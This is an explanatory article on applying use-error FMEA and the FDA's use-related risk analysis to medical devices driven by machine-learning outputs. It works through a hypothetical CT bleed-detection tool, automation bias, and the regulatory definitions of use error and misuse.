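# Use-Error FMEA for People Acting on Machine-Learning Outputs

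## Use errors, failure tables and model outputs

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding the ways a product could fail while engineers can still change the design. A team divides the product into parts and makes a table with one row for each way a part could fail, listing the consequences and what would prevent or soften the failure. Use-related FMEA uses the same kind of table for people's mistakes. Each row lists what a nurse, a driver or a plant operator could do wrong with a device, what harm would follow, and which design feature guards against it. Use-related FMEA comes from medical device engineering. Teams now also apply it to devices whose main product is the output of a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from examples to classify, predict or recommend.

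### The failure table

The US military published the first description of FMEA in 1949. *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a substantial shift in practice. Engineers had mostly relied on testing finished designs to find failures. FMEA required them to predict failures, rate them and deal with the critical ones before releasing the design.

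One of their examples, a circuit board, introduces the vocabulary. The board's job is to send a signal that starts a monitoring program. The *failure mode* is the way a part falls short of its job, which in this row is "board sends no signal". The *cause* is the physical or digital fault behind the failure mode, such as a damaged component. Analysts separate the two because several causes can produce the same failure mode. The local *effect* is that the monitoring program does not start, and the effect at the level of the whole machine is that the user gets no warning that something is wrong. The *safeguard* could be a duplicate circuit or a higher grade of component.

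Each row then gets three scores, often on a scale from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the final effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the failure mode is. Detection is how hard the failure is to notice in time to prevent the final effect, so a 10 means it is very hard to notice. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which can range from 1 to 1,000 and is used to rank rows, not to measure risk. Perreault and colleagues give sample scores of 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 10 for detection, for an RPN of 500. After a design change, the same row scores 10, 1 and 1, and its RPN drops to 10. Severity stays at 10 because that score assumes the failure has happened.

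Failure tables treated operators as people who notice failures and compensate for them long before anyone wrote rows about operators' own mistakes. *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the Department of Defense's military standard for the method, defined a "detection mechanism" as the way an operator or maintenance crew can discover a failure. A "compensating provision" was something an operator can do to cancel or reduce the failure's effect, and an "undetectable failure" was one the operator has no way to notice. The standard covered hardware and excluded software.

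### From parts to tasks

Usability engineers also treated the operator as a possible source of failure. Kaye and Crowley (2000) observed in *Medical Device Use-Safety*, guidance written for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that designers of medical devices studied how components fail but considered few of the ways users might go wrong. They wanted designers to treat users as critical components of a "device-user system", with limitations and failure modes of their own. They also cited research suggesting that hazards from using medical devices might be far more frequent and more serious than hazards from device failures. FMEA was among the methods they listed for studying such hazards.

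The table itself changes little. The National Research Council's *Methods for Evaluation* (2007) describes an engineer's version that starts from a component that fails and a human-factors version that starts from a user who commits an error. Both then trace the effect on the system. The one significant addition is a task analysis, a step-by-step description of what people do with the device. Each task replaces a component in the hardware table, and a *use error* replaces the failure mode. A use error is, roughly, an action or a failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. Regulators and standards bodies chose that term over "user error" to avoid blaming the user, so that analysts would also look for causes in a poor interface, inadequate training or an unforeseen setting.

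Ravizza, Diaz Lantada and colleagues call the result an "Application FMEA" in *Techniques for Usability Risk Assessment during Medical Device Design*. They recommend first describing in very fine detail how the device is used, then asking "what happens if…" at every step.

Home blood glucose meters supply a real case. With the early models, as Kaye and Crowley recount, users had to time the chemical reaction between the blood and the test strip themselves. Many did it badly, and the readings suffered. Set beside the circuit board, the problem fits the same columns:

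| Column | Hardware row | Use-error row |
|---|---|---|
| Part or task | Circuit board that starts a monitoring program | Let the blood react with the strip for a set time |
| Failure mode or use error | Board sends no signal | User stops too early or waits too long |
| Local effect | Monitoring program does not start | Meter gives an inaccurate reading |
| Final effect | User gets no warning of a fault | Patient acts on a wrong glucose value |
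| Cause | Damaged component | Device leaves the timing to the user |
| Safeguard | Duplicate circuit or better component | Meter times the reaction itself |

Later meters took over the timing, and this particular error disappeared along with the task.

Standards bodies and regulators adopted this approach in stages. In 2007, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published IEC 62366. The standard specified a process for manufacturers to analyse, design and validate the usability of a medical device as it relates to safety (IEC, 2007). The process addresses the risks of normal use, which includes use errors as well as correct use. Manufacturers can also use it to identify abnormal use, meaning deliberate violations, but not to assess the risks of that use. IEC 62366-1 replaced the standard in 2015, and IEC (2020) combined the new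 text with an amendment. A companion report lists FMEA as one of many usability methods, along with interviews, observation and simulation (IEC, 2016).

In the United States, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommended FMEA to help identify critical tasks, those that would or could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all. On 29 May 2026, the agency issued a second guidance document, on the human-factors information manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device. FDA staff explained it in a July briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The agency now prefers a use-related risk analysis (URRA), a table of tasks, use errors, harms and safeguards that can draw on an FMEA. In August, it also revised the 2016 guidance. According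 to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the revision added new definitions, including one for URRA, and left the underlying process largely unchanged.

Medicine has the most detailed rules, but the same reasoning applies in other fields. The National Research Council notes that the aerospace, defence and nuclear power industries had analysed the effects of human behaviour on critical systems for decades. Its examples of use error include an energy-plant operator who fails to detect and isolate a failed component, and a driver who fails to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

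### What a model gives its user

Machine-learning outputs reach people in several forms. A *label* assigns the case to a category, such as "bleeding suspected". A *score* is a number attached to the label, and many users take it for the model's confidence. A *highlighted region* marks the part of an image or signal the user should focus on. A *recommendation* proposes a step, such as a dose or a repair. In a *control action*, the system carries out the step itself, such as steering a car to keep it in its lane, and the person supervises.

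A hypothetical device looks for bleeding on head CT scans, the cross-sectional X-ray images that hospitals take after a fall or a suspected stroke. If the model finds signs of blood, the device labels the scan, colours the suspicious area and displays a score; otherwise it displays nothing. A radiologist reads every scan and decides what to report.

The display and a pressure gauge both present a result for a person to act on, but they can be wrong for different reasons. A gauge gives a false reading because a spring has worn out, a tube has blocked or someone has fitted it to the wrong pipe. The fault may go unnoticed for months, but a technician can find it by checking the gauge against a reference, and the gauge reads correctly after the repair. A trained model makes some mistakes even when every part of it works as built, because the patterns it learned from its training examples do not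 fit every new case. No repair would correct these mistakes, although a better model would make fewer or different ones.

In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the tool flags 95 of those along with 90 of the 900 clear scans. The radiologist sees 185 flagged scans, nearly half of them false alarms, and 815 unflagged scans, five of which show bleeding. The display is empty for those five, just as it is for the 810 clear scans. A score may help the radiologist sort the flagged scans, but a model can give a high score to a wrong label.

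A bleed that the device misses is close to what the 1980 military standard calls an undetectable failure, except that no part has failed. The radiologist can still catch the bleed if they examine unflagged scans as carefully as any others, which depends on the radiologist and the working day as much as on the device.

Model outputs also change which tasks matter. Kaye and Crowley ended their list of tasks for a glucose meter with a single entry in which the user reads the value, interprets it and acts on it. The 2016 FDA guidance lists reading, interpreting and deciding what to do next as three separate tasks. The user of a glucose meter does a good deal of handling before these tasks, such as pricking a finger and inserting a strip. The user of the CT tool handles almost nothing and spends nearly all of the work reading, interpreting and deciding. An observer can see little of this, and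 a wrong step may look just like a right one.

One of the FDA's own examples from 2026 has this problem. A manufacturer of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract changes the algorithm's ability to detect them but not the user interface. The agency puts the change in its lightest category, which requires only a short summary and a statement that the human-factors considerations are unaffected. The category determines what goes into the application, and the manufacturer must still manage risk. But the reasoning assumes that an unchanged screen means nothing has changed for the user. A doctor who has learned from experience which lesions the old version tends to miss may now be relying on a habit that no longer fits the new version.

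### Three problems for the people who use them

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to rely on the absence of one, and to discount other evidence. For example, a radiologist notices a thin bright rim along the inside of the skull on a CT scan but reports the scan as normal because the CT tool did not flag it.

A user misreads confidence when they take a model's score to mean something other than how often outputs with that score are correct. For example, an operator in a pipeline control room sees a leak alert with a score of 0.9 and shuts the line, believing a leak is 90% likely, when only a third of past alerts with that score were leaks.

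Mode confusion is a false belief about which state an automated system is in, and so about what it will do next. For example, a car's steering assistance switches off where the road markings have faded, and the driver, still trusting the car to hold its lane, glances down at a map.

In each case the person's actions may be ordinary. The radiologist signs the report as usual, the operator follows the shutdown procedure, and the driver looks away for a second or two, as drivers often do when the assistance is working. The error is in what the person believes about the machine, and that belief would have been harmless if the scan had been clear, the leak real or the assistance still on. A mistimed test strip is easier to put in a table because the task has a correct time and the user missed it. How far can a table of tasks and errors capture automation bias, misread confidence and mode confusion,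 and which of them need other methods?

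## Building a use-error table for an AI device, step by step

The FDA's May 2026 guidance includes a nine-column format for the use-related risk analysis (URRA). The columns are the task number, the user task, the possible use error, the hazardous situation, the potential harm, its severity, whether the task is critical, the safeguards ("risk control measures"), and the method for checking that the safeguards work. At the July briefing, FDA staff said that a URRA incorporates approaches "such as Failure Mode & Effect Analysis". A URRA also draws on known use problems and on formative evaluations, which are trials of early designs with users.

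An engineer who knows FMEA would recognise most of this URRA format, but it has no column for the cause of an error. It also has no columns for occurrence or detection, so it doesn't produce a risk priority number. A team that starts from an FMEA can keep those columns in its own records.

The hypothetical CT tool can show how a team fills in the table. The tool labels a scan, colours the suspicious area and displays a score from 0 to 1. It flags every scan that scores above a set threshold and moves flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The entries below are illustrations, not findings about a real product.

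### Users, uses and settings

The team first describes who uses the device, for what and where. The FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) asked for a separate description of each group of users whose abilities or responsibilities could change how they interact with the device. It also asked about features of the setting such as glare, noise and high levels of activity.

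The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), also a draft, proposes a longer list for devices that contain a machine-learning model. Users include the people who interpret the output, the technicians who install and maintain the software, and the administrators who help decide how to deploy it. The draft also recommends that manufacturers describe how much of the work the device automates compared with current practice, and which settings a user can change.

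The CT tool has at least four groups of users. Radiologists read scans by day in a quiet, dim room. At night a trainee reads alone, with the phone ringing and 40 scans waiting. An administrator sets the threshold for the whole hospital. Emergency doctors can see the flags on their own screens, although the manufacturer designed the tool for radiologists. A team that listed only radiologists as users would probably overlook the threshold.

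### Tasks and errors

The FDA draft of 2022 defines a task as one or more interactions with a device to achieve a desired result, which leaves the analyst to decide how finely to divide the work. If "read the scan" is a single task for the CT tool, the obvious error is "reader misses a bleed", which radiologists also do without any software. Splitting that task into "judge a flagged scan" and "judge an unflagged scan" lets the analyst ask how the tool changes the reading.

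For each task, the team then asks what the user could fail to perceive, understand or do. Suppose a reader opens a scan that the software never analysed, so the tool displays nothing. The reader may not notice that the analysis is missing, may think the blank display means the scan is clear, or may skip the slow pass through every image that they would otherwise have made.

The FDA describes the use-error column as "predicted wrong actions the user can take or not perform". The skipped pass fits that description. A failure of understanding is harder to write down, because the team has to phrase it as something an observer could see or a tester could ask about. For example, "Reader takes a score of 0.6 for a 60% chance of bleeding" describes a specific belief that a tester can check with a question and a designer can try to prevent, whereas "Reader misunderstands the output" is too vague.

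The team can take some rows from complaints about similar devices and from trials with early versions, so it doesn't have to imagine every error. This is why the FDA lists both sources alongside FMEA.

### From error to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. The FDA's 2022 draft put hazards and clinical harm in one column, but the final format has separate columns for the hazardous situation and the harm. This helps with a device like the CT tool, which never touches the patient. The tool can lead to harm only through a report and then another doctor's decision, and the team can now write down those steps.

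| # | User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set the threshold | Administrator raises it to reduce false alarms and does not tell readers | Tool misses more bleeds than readers expect | Untreated bleed, brain damage or death |
| 2 | Choose the next scan | Reader leaves unflagged scans until the end of the shift | Patient with a bleed that the tool missed waits hours for a report | Late treatment, brain damage or death |
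| 3 | Check that the tool has analysed the scan | Reader takes a blank display for a negative result when the analysis never ran | Reader gives a bleeding patient's scan only a light check | Untreated bleed, brain damage or death |
| 4 | Judge a flagged scan | Reader accepts a false flag | Report wrongly says that a stroke patient is bleeding, so doctors withhold a clot-dissolving drug | Permanent disability |
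| 5 | Judge a flagged scan | Reader dismisses a true flag after a run of false ones | Report says that a bleeding patient's scan is clear | Untreated bleed, brain damage or death |
| 6 | Judge an unflagged scan | Reader skims an unflagged scan | Report misses a bleed, and a doctor prescribes a blood thinner | Larger bleed, brain damage or death |
| 7 | Interpret the score | Reader takes the score for a probability | Reader gives too little weight to a correct flag with a middling score | Untreated bleed, brain damage or death |
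| 8 | Hide the coloured area to see the tissue beneath | Reader cannot find the control | Report comes a few seconds late | Annoyance |

Several of these errors do harm only when the model is also wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, a reader who skimmed all 815 unflagged scans could do harm only on the five that showed bleeding. The error in row 4 can do harm on the 90 false flags. The error in row 5 can do harm only when the model is right, as it was on the 95 true flags.

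The format has no column for the state of the model's output. The team can record it under the hazardous situation, as row 2 does, but nothing in the format prompts them to. The format also has no place for the number of occasions on which each error could do harm, even though that number ranges from five to 95 across the three ways of misjudging a scan.

### Severity and critical tasks

Manufacturers usually supply their own severity scale. The FDA draft of 2022 gives the example of a five-level scale from a standard such as ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. For the CT tool, a team could use these levels:

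1. inconvenience
2. brief injury that needs no treatment
3. injury that needs treatment but carries no risk of lasting damage
4. injury that is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage
5. death

Levels 4 and 5 match what the agency calls serious harm in that draft, so a task is critical if a use error in it could cause harm at either level, however unlikely the error is. For example, a task in which an error could plausibly kill someone is critical even if the team expects that error only once in ten years.

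By that rule, seven of the eight rows describe critical tasks. The column helps separate dangerous steps from harmless ones when a device has many handling steps, but it is much less useful for the CT tool, where almost every task feeds into one decision about whether a patient is bleeding. To decide which of the seven rows deserves the most work, the team still needs some estimate of likelihood. That estimate is hard to make when the reader may err and is also supposed to catch the model's errors.

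### Safeguards and tests

The FDA gives three kinds of safeguard as examples: design choices in the device itself, such as an interlock that blocks a step until the user has completed another; text and user interface choices; and labelling or instructions. Engineers generally prefer to change the device where they can, because a warning works only if the user remembers it at the right moment.

In its draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA similarly cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. It also warns that visual explanations of a model's output can seriously mislead people unless the manufacturer designs and tests them well for the intended users. For example, the coloured area on the CT scan may draw the reader's eye to a small bleed, or it may make a harmless patch of calcium look like one.

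| # | Severity | Critical task | Risk control measure | Validation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes | Display shows the current threshold and the date of the last change | Simulated use by administrators, knowledge question for readers |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | Software moves up any scan that has waited 30 minutes | Simulated session with a long reading list |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | Display shows "not analysed" instead of a blank | Simulated session that includes an unanalysed scan |
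| 4 | 4 | Yes | Reader outlines the bleed with the colouring switched off | Simulated session with false flags |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | Software sends dismissed flags to a second reader | Simulated session with a true flag after several false ones |
| 6 | 5 | Yes | Software withholds its result until the reader records a first impression | Simulated session with bleeds that the tool misses |
| 7 | 5 | Yes | Display replaces the score with the share of past scans at that score that showed bleeding | Knowledge question |
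| 8 | 1 | No | Button with a clear label | Part of a simulated session |

The order of the reading list largely defeats the safeguard in row 6, which is to withhold the tool's result from the reader. The tool moves flagged scans to the top, so a reader who reaches the bottom half of the list already knows that the tool found nothing in those scans. The team could mix some unflagged scans in among the flagged ones, but then some patients with bleeds would wait longer, and shortening that wait was the reason for reordering the list. Each row looks complete by itself, so the team will find this conflict only by reading across rows.

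The last column links each safeguard to a test. The FDA's two sample entries are a simulated-use scenario, in which testers watch people use the device in realistic conditions, and a knowledge task, in which testers ask questions to check what people have understood.

A question is a good way to test row 7, for example "Out of 100 scans with a score of 0.6, how many would you expect to show bleeding?" It has a correct answer only if the manufacturer has measured how often scans with that score show bleeding, so writing the test may reveal that the manufacturer hasn't done so. A question would be almost useless for row 6, because nearly all radiologists will say they examine unflagged scans carefully, including those who skim them overnight.

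One manufacturer asked the FDA whether to leave the last column blank for tasks outside the final validation study. FDA staff replied that a URRA should assess every user task, critical or not, and that the column should let a reviewer trace each safeguard to the final testing. They also said the test should include all necessary tasks in an order that reflects the natural workflow. For the CT tool, the simulation should therefore include hiding the coloured area, even though that task is not critical, because readers do it while judging the scan.

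The team then keeps the table up to date. Agency staff call the URRA a "living document" that the team should revise as it finds new hazards during design.

### Is the established process enough?

Nothing in the procedure so far is specific to machine learning, which people who want to keep the established process can cite in its favour. Describing users, listing tasks and tracing errors to harm make sense whatever is inside the device. If analysts overlook mistakes people make with model outputs, they need better prompts for identifying them.

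The process has also always covered hazards that arise when nothing breaks. In its draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA cites its 1996 position that manufacturers should identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, including those that result from user error. A trained model that misses a bleed while working as built is a hazard in normal conditions, so an analyst who leaves it out has misapplied the process.

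*Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024) is a position paper that follows this approach. Its authors work for two consultancies, Benkana Interfaces and Johner Institut, and for the manufacturers Siemens, Philips and Stryker. They identify AI-specific factors that can affect safe use, then work through the usability standard, IEC 62366-1, with those factors in mind to produce a step-by-step guide to finding, evaluating and reducing use-related risks. Their employers have practical experience of the existing process and would also bear much of the cost of replacing it.

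Standards bodies have chosen the same route for a planned third part of IEC 62366, on devices that use AI and machine learning. BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices* describes its scope as guidance for applying the process already defined in IEC 62366-1. DIN's *Medical devices*, the German standards body's project entry, lists a start date of 3 August 2026 and a document number that marks it as a committee draft.

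Rebecca Mathias and colleagues are more critical of the current rules but recommend a similar remedy. Their paper, *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, appeared in the journal NEJM AI before TU Dresden (2026) announced it in March. They reviewed usability and safety standards, regulatory guidance and research on AI in healthcare, and drew on discussions with experts. According to *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*, a summary from EKFZ for Digital Health, the research centre that led the work, they found that existing approval requirements only partly address the risks of human interaction with AI. They name seven such risks and offer seven recommendations that manufacturers can build into their existing documentation.

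Each of the seven risks can serve as a prompt for the CT tool:

| Risk | What it adds to the table | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Users misunderstand the output | The specific wrong belief in row 7 | What a given score really means |
| Users trust the tool too much or too little | Rows 4 and 5 as a pair | How much trust the tool deserves |
| Automation bias | The link in row 6 between a blank display and a quick look | How often readers skim |
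| Deskilling, the loss of skill through disuse | A new row for reading scans when the tool is down | When the loss becomes dangerous |
| Technostress, the strain of working with technology | No new row, but a possible cause of errors in several | Where to record a cause |
| Indication creep, the spread of a tool to uses beyond its approved one | A new row for emergency doctors | Whether the error counts as normal use |
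| System changes and different operating modes | Rows 1 and 3 | What the reader believed before the change |

Most of the benefit is in the use-error column, because the prompts help a team think of rows that it might have missed. Indication creep, for example, adds a row for emergency doctors, whom none of the eight rows covers. An emergency doctor could see no flag on a scan and send the patient home before the radiologist has reported. The new row raises the question of whether this is abnormal use, which the manufacturer does not have to assess under IEC 62366-1. In the 2022 draft, the FDA limited abnormal use to intentional acts that the manufacturer cannot reasonably prevent or control through interface design. A manufacturer that could have hidden the flags from emergency doctors' screens would struggle to call this abnormal use.

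Deskilling is hard to record in a use-error table because each row describes one person doing one task. If the software crashes, a trainee may miss a bleed because they have spent a year reading scans with its help, but no single reading in that year was an error. The researchers recommend monitoring for overreliance and misuse after a device reaches the market, which could catch changes that take months to develop. They have not yet tested their recommendations on actual devices, and pilot applications are the next step.

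### Prompts about information

In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that the risk assessment cover both user tasks and knowledge tasks, from installing the device to maintaining its performance and interpreting its results. Manufacturers should consider what could happen if users misunderstand information, misuse it or never receive it. For example, users may not realise that a model performs differently on different subtypes of a disease, or may be unable to tell that a device is not performing as expected.

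The agency also suggests that designers ask who needs the information and when, what else the user might be doing at the time, and whether the person who interprets the output will also operate the device.

For the CT tool, these questions might produce a ninth row. Suppose the tool finds large bleeds reliably but often misses thin ones along the inside of the skull. A reader who doesn't know this will treat a blank display as equally strong evidence against both kinds. The row would list that gap in knowledge, the safeguard could be an on-screen reminder, and a knowledge question would check whether readers had understood it. A reader could still answer the question correctly and later skim an unflagged scan. Row 6 covers that error, since the ninth row covers only what the reader knows.

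This advice is still a draft, so manufacturers cannot yet treat it as settled. In an earlier agenda, the FDA put the draft on its B-list, the lower of its two priority lists for guidance. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Emergo by UL, a firm that advises manufacturers, suggests displaying confidence levels and requiring users to check the output when confidence falls below a threshold. On the CT tool, this safeguard might catch some of the false flags in row 4. It would not help with row 6, because the tool shows no score on an unflagged scan. It could also make the problem in row 4 worse if readers came to assume that a flag with a high score needs no checking.

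The prompts also leave out the comparison that row 6 depends on, between how a radiologist reads with the tool and without it. Radiologists miss some bleeds without any software, and the tool may prompt them to find others. Its effect on safety depends on how many bleeds they miss with it that they would have found without it, and how many they find only because of it. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare the device's degree of automation with the current standard of care, but in the description of the device. The URRA has no column for how well the same reader would have done alone.

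## Whether following a wrong output counts as a use error

Row 4 of the CT tool's table lists "Reader accepts a false flag" as a use error. A radiologist could fairly object that they only followed the display. The manufacturer built the tool to point out bleeding, the tool coloured a harmless patch of calcium, and the radiologist reported a bleed. Whether that was a use error depends on the definition. The answer can affect which engineers study the problem, whether they test it with users, and whether they try to improve the model or the display.

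### The FDA's 2016 definition

In its 2016 guidance, the FDA sets four conditions for a use error:

- The user did something, or failed to do something, that differed from what the manufacturer expected.
- The result differed from what the user expected.
- Device failure was not the only cause of the result.
- The result caused harm or could have done so.

The false flag clearly meets two of these. The radiologist expected to file a correct report but filed a wrong one, and a stroke patient could go without a clot-dissolving drug as a result.

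The condition about device failure is less clear, because the tool may not have failed. In the earlier example, it flags 90 of 900 clear scans while working as built. Even if each false flag counts as a failure, it is rarely the only cause of a wrong report, since the radiologist can see the scan and disagree with the flag. The exclusion fits better where a device calculates a dose from measurements that the clinician never sees.

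The first condition causes the most trouble. Suppose one radiologist accepts the flag at a glance, while another studies the coloured area for two minutes and wrongly concludes that the tool is right. Both sign the same report, with the same consequences for the patient, but only the first made a use error, because the manufacturer expected readers to examine flagged scans.

"Expected" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what the manufacturer wants or what it predicts. A manufacturer that writes row 4 has predicted that some readers will accept false flags. If "expected" means predicted, accepting a false flag would no longer count as a use error once it was listed in the table. The definition works only if "expected" means what the manufacturer wants. The manufacturer then needs to specify how carefully readers should check, which a line in the manual making radiologists responsible for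 the diagnosis doesn't do.

### The international definition

The FDA revised its definitions in August 2026. According to Research Collective, the definitions now draw more directly on IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard. The standard's wording therefore matters to manufacturers in the United States too.

Under the amended standard (IEC, 2020), an action or a failure to act is a use error if it leads to a result that the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect, even if the action itself was expected and no harm could follow. By this definition, both radiologists made a use error, because the manufacturer intended correct reports. The term is less of an accusation than it sounds. According to the standard, users may be unaware of their use errors, and such errors often point to flaws in the interface.

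Under both definitions, whether an action counts as a use error depends on the result. The reader in row 6 who skims unflagged scans commits a use error only on the five of 815 scans where the tool missed a bleed, and only if the reader misses it too, even though the habit is the same on every scan.

Under the standard, a use error also occurs at the moment of action, so misreading a display or misinterpreting a number is a cause of a use error rather than a use error itself. Row 7, "Reader takes the score for a probability", would need rewriting as "Reader dismisses a correct flag with a middling score". The mistaken belief would move to a column for causes, which the URRA format lacks. Automation bias, misread confidence and mode confusion are likewise causes.

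The standard covers harm away from the device, when a user treats a patient based on what the device displayed. In one of its examples, a user misreads the display of a CT system, confuses left and right, and starts treatment on the wrong side. In another, a patient misreads a glucose meter and takes insulin when they needed sugar. The display was correct in both examples, whereas the radiologist in row 4 correctly reads a display that is wrong.

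### Malfunctions and ordinary mistakes

A note to the standard's definition of use error excludes unexpected results caused by a device malfunction. If every wrong output were a malfunction, following one would therefore never be a use error.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), European guidance that the group has since revised, takes a narrower view. It describes a malfunction or deterioration as a device failing to achieve or maintain the performance its manufacturer intended when people use it according to the information supplied. One example is a sudden software error that makes a device give a patient the wrong dose.

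For a trained model, intended performance is usually a rate. Suppose the manufacturer of the CT tool specifies that it will find at least 90 of every 100 bleeds. The tool finds 95, so its five misses are within specification. The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the training examples, and the tool finds only 70. It is now malfunctioning, but nobody could tell that from a single scan, because a miss looks the same at either rate.

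One event can therefore be recorded in several ways. Suppose the tool displays nothing on a scan with a thin bleed, a trainee reports the scan as clear, and another doctor prescribes a blood thinner. Under the FDA's 2016 definition, the record depends on two further facts:

| | Trainee examined every image, as instructed | Trainee skimmed the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Tool performs to specification | Neither | Use error |
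| Tool performs below specification | Model error | Both |

The model's output was wrong in all four cases, but only the bottom row counts as a device fault. Read literally, the international definition instead makes the top-left case a use error, because the report was not the one the manufacturer intended. In the bottom-right case, an investigator who blames the malfunction could cite the standard's note as grounds for not recording a use error. Two manufacturers could therefore record the same event differently without misreading the rules. The choice can also affect whether the manufacturer has to report the event to a regulator.

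The classification also affects which scenarios a team tests during design. Under IEC 62366-1, manufacturers describe "hazard-related use scenarios", sequences of tasks that could lead to harm, and choose their final user tests from among them. These scenarios exclude device failures unless a use error caused the failure. If a team treats every wrong output as a device failure, "reader follows a wrong output" is left off the list. Engineers may then work on reducing false flags without watching a radiologist respond to one.

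The top-left case needs particular attention because a model that works as built will keep producing it. Nobody broke a rule and nothing malfunctioned, but a patient with a bleed still received a blood thinner. According to the FDA's 2016 guidance, some hazards involve both use and device failure, but this case involves neither in the usual sense. A team can keep the case in the analysis by writing its row before debating how to label it.

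### Deliberate shortcuts

Many people who rely too much on a device do so without noticing. Others choose to. Suppose a trainee with 40 scans waiting decides to sign off unflagged scans after a glance, although the instructions tell readers to examine every image. Three terms could apply:

- **Normal use** follows the instructions, or accepted practice where a device has none. It includes honest mistakes.
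- **Abnormal use** is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the interface.
- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It may be deliberate or accidental.

Normal and abnormal use are terms from the medical standard IEC 62366-1. Reasonably foreseeable misuse comes from ISO 14971, the medical risk-management standard, and road-vehicle safety standards use a similar category. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains that IEC 62366-1 is based on a "good user" who forgets, overlooks or misunderstands things, while ISO 14971 also covers a "bad user" who knowingly ignores safety instructions.

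In one of the institute's examples, a hospital technician disables the alarms on a respirator because they are distracting. This is abnormal use and falls outside IEC 62366-1, but ISO 14971 still applies if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. Neither standard covers unforeseeable misuse, such as a surgeon using a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental brain surgery.

The trainee's shortcut is deliberate and contrary to the instructions, so it does not look like normal use. It isn't abnormal use either, because the manufacturer could still discourage it through the interface. Row 6 lists one safeguard, withholding the tool's result until the reader records a first impression, so the manufacturer can hardly claim that skimming is beyond its control.

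Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* argues that the 2015 edition of the standard does not cover deliberate acts that are foreseeable and within the manufacturer's control. A note in the version with the 2020 amendment classes an intended but erroneous action as a use error if it is not abnormal use. That would cover the trainee if skimming counts as "erroneous", but a hospital with too few radiologists might call it a sensible way to reach urgent cases sooner. ISO 14971 makes it unnecessary to settle whether skimming is erroneous, since people under pressure predictably take shortcuts.

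The FDA's 2016 guidance also asks manufacturers to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse as far as possible, including use by people they did not design the device for. Emergency doctors who can see the CT tool's flags are an example. The guidance recommends specific warnings in the labelling for such misuse.

### A new algorithm behind the same screen

The same uncertainty arises when a manufacturer changes a model. In one FDA example, a lesion detector gets a new algorithm but keeps the same interface. The agency uses a flowchart to decide how much human-factors information the application should include.

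Under the flowchart, the manufacturer of a modified device first checks whether the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling have changed. If none of these has changed, the application falls into Category 1 and needs only a conclusion and a high-level summary. Otherwise, the manufacturer checks whether the change adds or affects critical tasks. If it does not, the application falls into Category 2, which requires a detailed rationale. If it does, the manufacturer considers the interface's complexity, its history of use errors and the existing safeguards to decide whether Category 2 is still enough or whether the application needs Category 3, a full report with user testing.

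The lesion detector's manufacturer leaves the flowchart at the first of these questions and never reaches the one about critical tasks. According to the sample wording in the FDA's slides, the interface, labelling and training are unaffected and no additional safeguards are necessary. But when the manufacturer of an implanted infusion pump enlarges its reservoir, the labelling has to give the new volume. This puts the application in Category 2, which requires more human-factors paperwork than the detector's new algorithm does.

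A made-up example shows what the flowchart could miss. Suppose the old software finds 80 of 100 lesions, and nearly all of the 20 it misses are flat. Doctors have learned to look for flat lesions themselves and find 15 of the 20, leaving five undetected. The new software finds 90, but most of the 10 it misses are raised lesions hidden behind folds. Doctors keep looking for flat ones and find only four of the 10, leaving six undetected. The doctor and the software together miss one more lesion than before, even though the software alone misses half as many.

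FDA staff have an answer to this criticism. At the July 2026 briefing, someone asked whether a Category 1 device had to meet the same validation testing standard as a similar Category 3 device. Staff said it did, because the category governs the submission, "not what human factors processes should be applied". Manufacturers should also keep their human-factors records whether or not they send them to the agency. The guidance includes a comparative use-related risk analysis for finding how modifying a device changes its risks.

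That reply is correct about the scope of the guidance. A careful manufacturer could use the comparative table to work out where doctors now need to look for themselves, then test the new version with people who are used to the old one. But the flowchart does not call for either step, and a reviewer who receives only the summary would be unlikely to notice the omission.

The example also depends on a narrow reading of "user interface". The FDA's 2016 definition includes the "logic of operation of each device component", and according to Research Collective, the revised definition still lists device logic. The algorithm decides when an alert appears, so a manufacturer could reasonably treat a new algorithm as a change to the interface. The change would also fall outside Category 1 if the labelling gives the share of lesions that the old version found, because the manufacturer would have to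 update that figure. The flowchart then moves on to critical tasks.

### How other rules treat over-reliance

Some rules address over-reliance without calling it a use error. US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. One is that the software must not analyse medical images, so the CT tool remains a device. Another is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

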